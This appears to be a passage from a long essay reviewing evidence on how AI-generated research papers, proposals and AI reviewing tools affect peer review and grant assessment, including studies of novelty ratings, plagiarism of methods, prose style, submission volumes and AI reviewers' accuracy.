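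These reviewers had reasons to be harsh. They knew an AI system had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. But both reviewers praised the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. Some of the faults are also obvious to anyone. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review, and one had no figures in its main text, while the human team's paper had 15.

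The verdicts differ less from the workshop's than they seem to, because Lu and colleagues also thought that none of their papers belonged at a main conference. There is no direct comparison of the judges. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that an ordinary reviewer with a few hours to spare might not establish whether an AI-generated finding is correct, new and useful. They could have tested this by sending the agents' papers to ordinary reviewers who did not know where the papers came from.

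The reviews give some idea of what such reviewers would have caught. Any scientist can see that six failures do not prove that nothing works. A researcher from a neighbouring field could also have asked why the first paper studied five personality traits that looked hand-picked to Africa. But Nguyen also recognised the second paper's methods as those of two earlier papers, which he named, and this required knowing the literature on this exact problem.

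The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on the one question repeated with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the study is better evidence of what a well-informed reviewer notices than of what AI can do now.

### Ideas before and after the work

Grant reviewers have a harder task, because they judge research before anyone has done it. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University compared human and AI ideas for research on language models. Forty-nine researchers wrote ideas, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others on the same topics, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which came from the AI. On average, the reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, more exciting and more likely to work.

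Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea from them, without being told whether it came from a human or an AI. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. After an average of 103 hours' work, they handed in their code and a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results blind. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas before and after they were carried out.

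| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished lower on all four, but with only 19 human and 24 AI projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The differences seem more reliable if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence. People spent an average of 94 hours carrying out each AI idea, compared with 113 for each human idea. Reviewers still rated the two groups about equally for code quality and how faithfully they had followed the idea.

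The gap arose partly because the first reviewers gave ideas the benefit of the doubt. One called an AI idea exciting provided that the experiments showed a significant improvement, which was still unknown. Another AI idea, for making a model adapt to different cultures, included a plan to have native speakers and cultural experts rate the model's answers. A reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the answers had improved. Researchers dropped human studies in this way from six AI ideas and from none of the ideas written by humans. Leaving those six out does not change the result, so unrealistic plans explain only a little of the gap.

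Like Collins's imitation game, the blind comparison tested proposals as technical talk. Practising researchers were the judges, and the AI system did better than people who do such research for a living. Carrying out the ideas added a test that Collins's game left out, and it exposed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely worked, which the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

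Early scores were also poor predictors of how the ideas turned out. Si and colleagues report mostly weak correlations between early and late scores, and a moderately negative one for the excitement scores of AI ideas. Some of this is noise in the reviews. If the early and late averages each had a reliability of 0.5, which is normal for about four reviewers, they would correlate at only 0.5 even if the ideas' true quality never changed. The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and the system that generated the AI ones is now old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other fields or current models. Reviewers' difficulty in predicting outcomes probably does carry over, since grant funders have found the same with human proposals.

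### Old methods under new names

Reviewers may rate an idea as novel because they do not recognise the earlier work it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents had borrowed from earlier work and to look for the sources. Of these, 36 were new proposals made with Si and colleagues' system, on topics the experts had named as their own. Another four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and the other ten were papers by an early version of the AI Scientist.

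The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step for step). A score of 4 meant the document had taken a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 per cent. The figure is 36 per cent if it includes cases in which they could not reach the authors.

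One of Si and colleagues' four examples proposed a "resonance graph" to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answer. A paper published in 2023 had already done this with a weighted adjacency matrix, a table recording how strongly each pair of items is connected. Any such table can be drawn as a graph, so the two are equivalent. The rest of the proposal also matched the paper, as the paper's authors agreed. The expert reviewers in the 2024 study had missed the overlap.

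Those reviewers worked in the field, but that experience alone did not keep them from being misled. They were scoring novelty and feasibility in a mixed pile of proposals and had no reason to suspect that an old method had been renamed. A reviewer who knows a field mainly through conversation with its specialists might be even easier to mislead, because "resonance graph" sounds new and nobody in the field uses the phrase. Reviewers need to know enough mathematics to recognise the old method despite its new name.

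There is no comparable figure for human-written proposals to set against the 24 per cent. Researchers also reinvent methods and fail to cite them, so experts searching human proposals for borrowing would find some too. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too ready to see it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more, and the published figures account for this. The study therefore can't show that AI systems borrow more than people do, but it does show that expert ratings of novelty can be wrong in a way that an hour of searching for plagiarism might correct.

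### Polished prose as a signal

A reviewer who can't judge a proposal's content may go by how well it is written. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that 80 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the others are well written. A well-written proposal then has a two-in-three chance of being good. If AI makes nearly all proposals well written, that chance falls to about one in two, and good writing no longer helps the reviewer identify good proposals. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a plausible paper used to be a signal because producing one took time and expertise, which deterred many people who had nothing to report.

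The best evidence that the signal has weakened comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, a study in *Science*. They collected 2.1 million preprints from three repositories, covering most of the sciences, and estimated from the wording of each abstract whether an AI model had helped to write it. They measured complexity by reversing a standard score of how easy a text is to read:

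reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Sentences of 20 words, averaging 1.6 syllables per word, score about 51. Sentences of 30 words, averaging 2 syllables per word, score about 7, which counts as much more complex. The researchers judged the quality of preprints from 2023 or later by whether they had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

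More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024, and with other measures of style, such as promotional language.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. But they measure quality by reviewers' own decisions and scores, so the prose can't have hidden the weakness very well from these reviewers. Some may have seen that the research was weak despite the prose. Others may have come to dislike writing that sounds like a chatbot, in which case they were still using the prose to judge the research. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Nor can they show that AI caused the lower ratings, since people with weak results may use it more. The data also predate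 current models, which can write plainly when asked, though in 2026 both reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study still found the AI agents' papers hard to read.

Losing polish as a signal of quality has a benefit, because reviewers who relied on it were partly judging people's English. After starting to use AI, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43 to 89 per cent, depending on the repository, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, most likely because writing in English had been harder for the first group. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that reviewers will now fall back on the author's reputation and institution, which would take away much of what these researchers have gained.

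### AI text in grant applications

Funders keep rejected applications confidential, so researchers can rarely study them. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, were able to include them by obtaining all the proposals that two large American universities had sent to NIH and NSF. They added the agencies' public awards. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) gives the totals as 5,700 proposals and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025.

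From 2023 on, the abstracts fell into two groups. In one, hardly any sentences showed signs of AI, and in the other about 10 to 15 per cent did. Even the proposals in the second group were mostly human-written, unlike the AI-generated ideas that Si and colleagues tested. Qian and colleagues measured how distinctive each abstract was by its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, using the same kind of text comparison as Franzoni and colleagues. They then compared proposals by the same researcher that contained different amounts of AI text.

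Among funded NSF and NIH proposals, those with more AI text were less distinctive. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH. To test whether AI had only made the wording more alike, the research team had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, and their distinctiveness hardly changed. The projects themselves therefore seem to have been more conventional. Using AI may have led researchers towards familiar ideas, or they may have used it more for routine proposals and written the adventurous ones themselves.

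The same increase in AI use was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding at NIH, but with no detectable change at NSF. NIH projects with more AI text in their abstracts also produced about 5 per cent more papers in their first year or two, but not detectably more highly cited ones.

Study sections may have liked the clearer writing or the safer ideas in proposals written with AI. Or neither may have mattered, if researchers also put more work into the proposals for which they used AI. Boudreau and colleagues' seed-grant experiment weakly supports the safer-ideas explanation, since its reviewers seemed to mark down the most novel proposals. Qian and colleagues had the agencies' decisions but not the reviewers' comments, which might have shown which explanation was right.

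In Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'*, Rees, the lead author of a study of the problem, says that AI is making panels' claim to tell excellent ideas from merely good ones "increasingly hollow". The mock NIH panels had cast doubt on that claim before AI arrived. Rees and colleagues suggest that funders could use AI to shortlist applicants whose records match their applications. That would catch some empty promises, but it would also give more weight to applicants' track records, which are short for newcomers.

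UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is changing how it assesses applications, partly in response to generative AI. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, counts eight measures and notes that tighter budgets have also increased competition for grants.

### Who answers for the work

In nearly all these trials, the judges were researchers in the field. Reviewers from outside it are less equipped to judge the work, and AI-generated research arguably weakens their position further by removing what they rely on. They can't look up an AI system's career. No seminar has discussed its results, so they can't learn what the field thinks of them. And if the person who submitted the work doesn't understand it either, there may be no specialist to defer to.

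The usual reply to the first point is that a human author is still responsible for the work. Since July 2025, NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own, and NSF holds researchers responsible for the accuracy and originality of what they submit. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose in *Managing Verification Debt* that an accountable person should approve each important step of a project that uses AI, and either have the open questions checked or explicitly accept the risk.

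Being accountable gives an author a good reason to check the work, but not the knowledge to do it. Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that a senior researcher may quickly assess an AI system's use of a familiar method but be unable to assess a claim from another field, which should then go to someone who can. For example, if a cell biologist uses AI to design the statistical analysis in a proposal, a panel that trusts the biologist's record is relying on a record that doesn't cover statistics. The same problem arises when a biologist relies on a human statistician, but then the panel can ask to see the statistician's record.

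Many reviewers also judge work without knowing who wrote it. The ICLR workshop, the seed-grant competition and ALMA's reviews of telescope proposals all hid authors' names. Not knowing the author matters more in mathematics, where referees read less closely when they trust the author, and on grant panels that weigh an applicant's past publications.

An AI system could even have a more complete record than a person does. A developer could publish how many papers a system had written, how many of them experts had rejected, and what was wrong with them. Lu and colleagues partly did this by reporting all three of their submissions and the system's typical faults, but a complete record would also include the papers they had filtered out beforehand. Such a record would soon be out of date, because companies replace their models every few months.

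### Whether specialists can still check it

Before a human-written paper reaches a referee, its author has usually presented it to colleagues and argued about it with co-authors. An editor who keeps in touch with the field may have heard what people think of the result, as Collins had with Weber's paper. When an AI agent has just finished a paper, nobody has discussed it yet. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts as an example of output arriving faster than a community can digest it.

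Even when an AI-generated result is new to a field, the field has often discussed the question behind it for years. Ma argues that novelty and significance are partly social judgements, and that a reviewer can form a first opinion of them from an abstract and a sense of the field. Checking validity takes longer, because the reviewer has to trace the argument through its evidence, methods and assumptions. If so, an outsider who can follow the field's discussions can still judge whether an AI-generated result would matter, and mainly lacks second-hand opinions about whether it is right.

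This seems correct for significance but is too optimistic about novelty, at least for AI-generated work. The reviewers who passed the "resonance graph" had a good sense of their field, but the method looked new only because the system had renamed it.

Reviewers also learn about a paper by questioning its author, as Katz questioned Wiles. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received much criticism from AI reviewers and mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They did not rethink the data or the method. A referee who asks such an agent for a revision may get a more cautious statement of the same weak result.

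However, AI-written work can still fall within a human specialist's field. Africa and Nguyen found serious faults and were confident about them. Gupta and Pruthi's experts traced methods to their sources once they knew to look. A panel that includes such a specialist can defer to them on an AI-written proposal as it would on a human-written one. A suitable specialist will usually exist, since the AI-assisted proposals at NIH and NSF were closer than others to work the agencies had recently funded. Finding one would be much harder for work that ranged across many fields, as the Riemann proof did, and in most sciences reviewers could not use a proof checker instead.

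The main difficulty is specialists' time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions because each required reviewers who knew that exact problem and could spend days on a review. Si and colleagues paid their reviewers $50 per review, and the reviewers typically spent 45 minutes on each. Most members of an ordinary panel have less time than that. Deferring to a specialist works only if the specialist has read the proposal properly, and one who hasn't may also be judging it by its prose.

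Ma proposes making papers easier to check by having authors submit a "blueprint" with each one, a map that links every claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions. Ma has built a prototype. The idea comes from large Lean projects, which divide a long proof into small pieces so that many people can work on it, including some who aren't experts in the subject. An outsider could then check one link, such as whether an experiment had the control group that a claim depends on, without mastering the whole argument. An AI system could produce a tidy blueprint for a bad paper as easily as it writes the paper, so someone would still have to check that the evidence supports each claim and that the map includes every important claim and assumption.

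## AI tools that review papers

If specialists are too busy to check AI-written papers, AI tools may be able to do some of the checking. Such a tool could also help a reviewer from another field, but only if most of its criticisms are good and the reviewer can tell which ones are wrong.

### More papers than reviewers can read

The preprint server arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators, who screen papers but do not referee them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a tighter limit of two new papers a month per submitter from 1 October, as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. October's total still rose to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint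 server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap does not limit how many people can post one or two papers a month.

Journals are under similar pressure. Submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, according to figures cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). On one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over several years, while the share that researchers accepted fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024. If invitations had exactly doubled, researchers would have accepted only about 2 per cent more of them in total.

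### What cheaper writing does to review

Achim models peer review as choices made by researchers, an editor and reviewers. Researchers know how good their own work is and choose how much each paper attempts, which is its scope. The editor sees the scope but not the quality, and decides in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect each hour to establish more scientific knowledge.

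Scope helps the editor tell researchers apart because weaker ones gain too little from an ambitious paper to justify the work. They will not imitate stronger researchers as long as

gain from being reviewed as a stronger researcher ≤ extra cost of the more ambitious paper.

Suppose making a weak paper look like a strong one brings a benefit of 3 but takes effort equivalent to 5. If AI reduces that effort to 2, imitation becomes worthwhile. The editor can respond by demanding even more ambitious papers, which take longer to review, or by reviewing strong and weak papers more alike, so that strong papers are reviewed less deeply than they deserve and weak ones more deeply.

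Either way, an hour of reviewing verifies less, so reviewers volunteer fewer hours and the loss grows. In one version of the model, if 10 per cent more reviewing time would yield 5 per cent more verified knowledge, this drop in hours makes the loss a third larger. Achim proves that beyond some level of technology, making papers easier to write no longer increases either verified knowledge or reviewing time, and that under further conditions both keep falling. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier writing would reduce neither.

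The model doesn't estimate where that level lies, so it can't show whether science has reached it. It also assumes that researchers always benefit from deeper review, because deeper review confirms more of what is true in their papers. Authors whose papers would not survive a careful reading want shallower review, so the prediction that weak papers get too much scrutiny may not hold for them. What Kusumegi and colleagues found about complex prose fits the more general point that editors learn less from a visible feature once it becomes easy to produce.

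Achim also assumes that AI makes writing take less effort but not reviewing. If a tool reduced the time a given check takes, verified knowledge and the hours reviewers volunteer would each rise or stay the same in the model.

### Forty-five scientists rate the reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviews with the published referee reports on 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. The papers appeared in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Three AI models reviewed the version of each paper that the referees had seen. The models could open the paper's supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites. They could make at most five criticisms of each paper.

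The team split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating them. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether those rated above 0 had enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

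| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer, while the other two models' small leads could be due to chance.

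Kim and colleagues call the limit of five criticisms a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it probably improved the AI reviewers' results on this measure by favoring serious faults over trivial ones. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged about nine criticisms. The best human reviewers did far better by number, with criticisms that met all three standards in 544 ratings, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2 and 244 for the worst human reviewers. An author would therefore get about as many fully useful points from GPT-5.2 as from the worst human reviewer, but fewer poor ones.

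### Counting overlap

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers make the same criticism, meaning they find the same fault in the same part of the paper. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so they used an AI model to do the matching and corrected for its error rate in a sample checked by hand. They report the results in several ways, which give very different numbers.

Pair overlap is the share of matching pairs when every criticism by one reviewer is paired with every criticism by another. Coverage is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that the other also makes. If one reviewer makes eight criticisms, another makes nine, and they have two in common, then two of the 72 possible pairs match and the pair overlap is about 3 per cent. The second reviewer has made two of the first one's eight criticisms, so coverage is 25 per cent. The real figures for two human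 reviewers were similar, at 3 and 26 per cent.

For two AI reviewers, pair overlap was 21 per cent, about six times the human figure. Some of this gap comes from the AI reviewers' shorter lists. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share one, their pair overlap is 6 per cent (1 of 16 possible pairs), even though each covers a quarter of the other's list. Allowing for list length, the AI reviewers repeated one another roughly three times as much as the human reviewers did.

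A single AI reviewer raised 27 per cent of the criticisms that a human reviewer raised, about the same share as a second human would. Three AI reviewers together raised 46 per cent. The three criticised 83 per cent of the parts of the paper that the human criticised, but often for a different reason.

The 26 per cent figure, which has a different base from the others, is the share of AI criticisms that none of the paper's human reviewers had made. The scientists rated 82 per cent of these as correct, and 48 per cent met all three standards. At about four criticisms per AI review, that is one such criticism meeting all three standards for every two reviews.

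### Knowledge of the literature without the conversation

The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers, in 54 of 260 comments, was that the models lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist rating the review agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them in-house and nobody expects authors to publish them. In another 46 comments, the scientists called the AI reviewers' demands too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

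Collins would expect this weakness, because the models have learned from far more text than any referee could read but have not spent years talking to particle physicists. The result supports Reyes-Galindo and Duarte's view that reading alone does not teach people what a field's specialists take for granted. An outsider's ignorance can still be useful, and a physicist might reasonably want CERN to publish more.

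The models did well at work that referees tend to skip. The scientists praised their attention to statistics in 45 comments and their reading of the submitted code in 28. One scientist was impressed that a model had read the code at all, because this takes too long to be a regular part of reviewing. Editors get similar help from a statistical reviewer who does not know the disease being studied.

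### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for errors in mathematics and computer science papers and suggests improvements, but does not score them. Submissions to the ICLR conference rose from 11,672 in 2025 to 19,809 in 2026.

A model that has to check a long proof in one attempt can run out of space for its reasoning. Running it repeatedly can produce many false alarms. If each attempt lists ten suspected errors and has a one-in-ten chance of including the real one, somebody has to go through about 100 to find it. The Google tool instead divides the paper by theme and gives the harder parts more computing time. A separate AI agent checks each part and can refer to the whole paper. Another agent then merges the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web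 to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist.

The team tested the tool on 29 errors in equations and proofs, from 26 papers whose mistakes had led to corrections or retractions. The tool found 26 of the 29 errors (90 per cent), compared with 16 (55 per cent) for a single attempt by the model it runs on, Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few errors, the tool's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 96 per cent. Jayaram and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the tool raised, which matters because a tool that flagged every line would have found all 29 errors. The mistakes were also already public, so the model's training data may have included some of them.

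Authors submitting to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, could run an earlier version of the tool once before the deadline. It reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Of the 857 authors who answered a survey, more than 90 per cent found the feedback mostly or very helpful. Twelve per cent of respondents at STOC and 35 per cent at ICML said it had exposed a theoretical gap that took over an hour to fix. One author had to change or add seven or eight pages because of a bug.

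But only 56 per cent of the STOC authors and 65 per cent of the ICML authors considered the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors can often dismiss a false criticism quickly because they know their own papers well, but a referee from another specialty would find it much harder to spot the errors in the same report.

The team proposes four roles for AI in peer review and names a danger of each.

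| Role | What the AI does | Who decides | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for authors | Finds faults before submission | Human reviewers and editors | Weak papers lose their obvious faults and look strong |
| Tool for reviewers | Explains the paper, suggests flaws and drafts reviews | Human reviewers and editors | Reviewers check the AI's report instead of the paper, or defend its mistakes |
| Supporting reviewer | Writes its own review, with or without a rating | A human editor | False criticisms affect decisions |
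| Full automation | Reviews papers and decides | The AI system | Opinion becomes less diverse |

Google's trials involved only the first role, but reviewers have already tried the others without permission. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR in 2026, against the conference's rules. The estimate comes from Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text.

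### Checking published results with ChatGPT

The best randomised evidence on people working with AI comes from a related task, checking whether published results follow from the authors' data and code. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, divided 288 researchers into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and the rest had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

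| Teams | Reproduced the results |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| With AI help | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| Led by AI | 13 of 35 (37%) |

The AI-led teams were slower, found fewer errors and proposed weaker tests. Teams with AI help found significantly fewer major errors (those that could affect a paper's claims) than teams without AI.

These events took place in 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37 per cent figure can't be used to judge current models. The difference between the first two groups may persist with newer models, because it could depend on people's habits. A team that can ask ChatGPT where the errors are may read less of the code, though the experiment does not establish that this caused the difference. The AI-led teams most closely resemble a reviewer who knows too little about a field to do more than pass on an AI system's verdict.

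### Wide use or restraint

Jayaram and colleagues argue that people cannot keep up with AI-assisted writing, so AI will have to do more checking. They point out that if arXiv had run even a single model call on the papers in their test, it would have caught more than half of the errors before the papers appeared. An author or moderator can run such a check without finding a willing specialist. In Achim's model, anything that reduces the time reviewers need also helps.

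You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, want AI to check evidence and leave behind a record that others can inspect. They object to tools that imitate human reviews or predict human scores, because human scores already rest partly on proxy signals. In their model, reviewers properly check a share q of papers and judge the rest by proxies. If r is the variance of the proxies' errors divided by the variance of the papers' true value, then

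correlation of scores with true value = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r).

With r = 1, the correlation is 0.89 when reviewers check half of the papers and 0.80 when they check a quarter. This formula assumes that every score blends the two kinds of judgement. If each paper instead gets one kind or the other, as You and colleagues describe, (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlations fall to 0.82 and 0.76, which strengthens their case. A tool that runs the code or tests a proof raises q, while one that predicts scores leaves q unchanged.

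Restricting AI to checks would also suit the tools, which were better at statistics and code than at judging what is normal in a field. Even then, similar models are likely to miss the same faults. If authors fix every fault a tool finds and the editor then runs the same tool, the second report will be short, and the remaining faults will mostly be ones it cannot detect. Agreement among several AI reviewers may be little more informative than a single review, much as agreement within the mock NIH panels did not make their scores reliable.

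The evidence therefore supports giving AI tools to authors and adding one AI report to the human reports more than replacing a panel with AI. Kim and colleagues found that replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer would barely increase the overlap between reviews. But a human still has to decide which of the AI's criticisms to believe.

### Whether an outsider can tell when the AI is wrong

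None of these studies asked people from outside a field to separate good AI criticisms from bad but plausible ones. Indirect evidence suggests outsiders could catch some mistakes but not others.

Anyone who reads a paper carefully can catch a false claim that something is missing from it. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study mentioned this fault in 37 comments. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a paper on air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. The scientist rating this criticism pointed to the passage and equation that made the correction, which an outsider could also have found. An outsider could not have learned about CERN's customs from the particle physics paper in the same way.

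Specialists often disagreed as well. Two of them independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a criticism was correct. They would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time by chance, because they considered most criticisms correct. These figures imply that when one specialist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time.

Kim and colleagues built an AI judge to apply the same three standards. On nearly the same set of papers, it passed 89 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three, whereas the human specialists had passed 60 per cent, so an AI judge is not an obvious solution.

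*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes how researchers handled two AI results that they could not accept without checking. In the first, a model reviewed a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough and identified a gap in its security argument. The argument required two short digests of a proof to match for every random choice, but the preprint's construction made them match only with high probability. The Google team asked two outside cryptographers to check this criticism, and they confirmed that the flaw was fatal, though the model had also raised less relevant issues. The preprint's authors acknowledged the gap.

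In the second case, the model gave Euiwoong Lee a proof for an approximation problem, using measure theory that Lee did not know. The proof had some gaps, and Lee could not fully verify it at first. Lee asked for a reference for each difficult step, looked the references up and gave them back to the model. Lee could understand the resulting version, despite having no formal training in measure theory beyond an undergraduate course almost twenty years earlier.

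A reviewer from another field could check an AI tool's criticism by asking for a counterexample, a line of code or a passage in the paper that supports it. This would not work for a criticism about what a field considers important or normal, because there may be no such evidence. The reviewer still needs to ask a specialist, or to know the field well enough to tell what its specialists would say.

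Researchers could use Kim and colleagues' collection for a direct test by asking scientists from neighbouring fields to rate the same criticisms and comparing their ratings with the specialists'. Each criticism would need ratings from several specialists, since one specialist's opinion is a poor standard for deciding whether a criticism is wrong.
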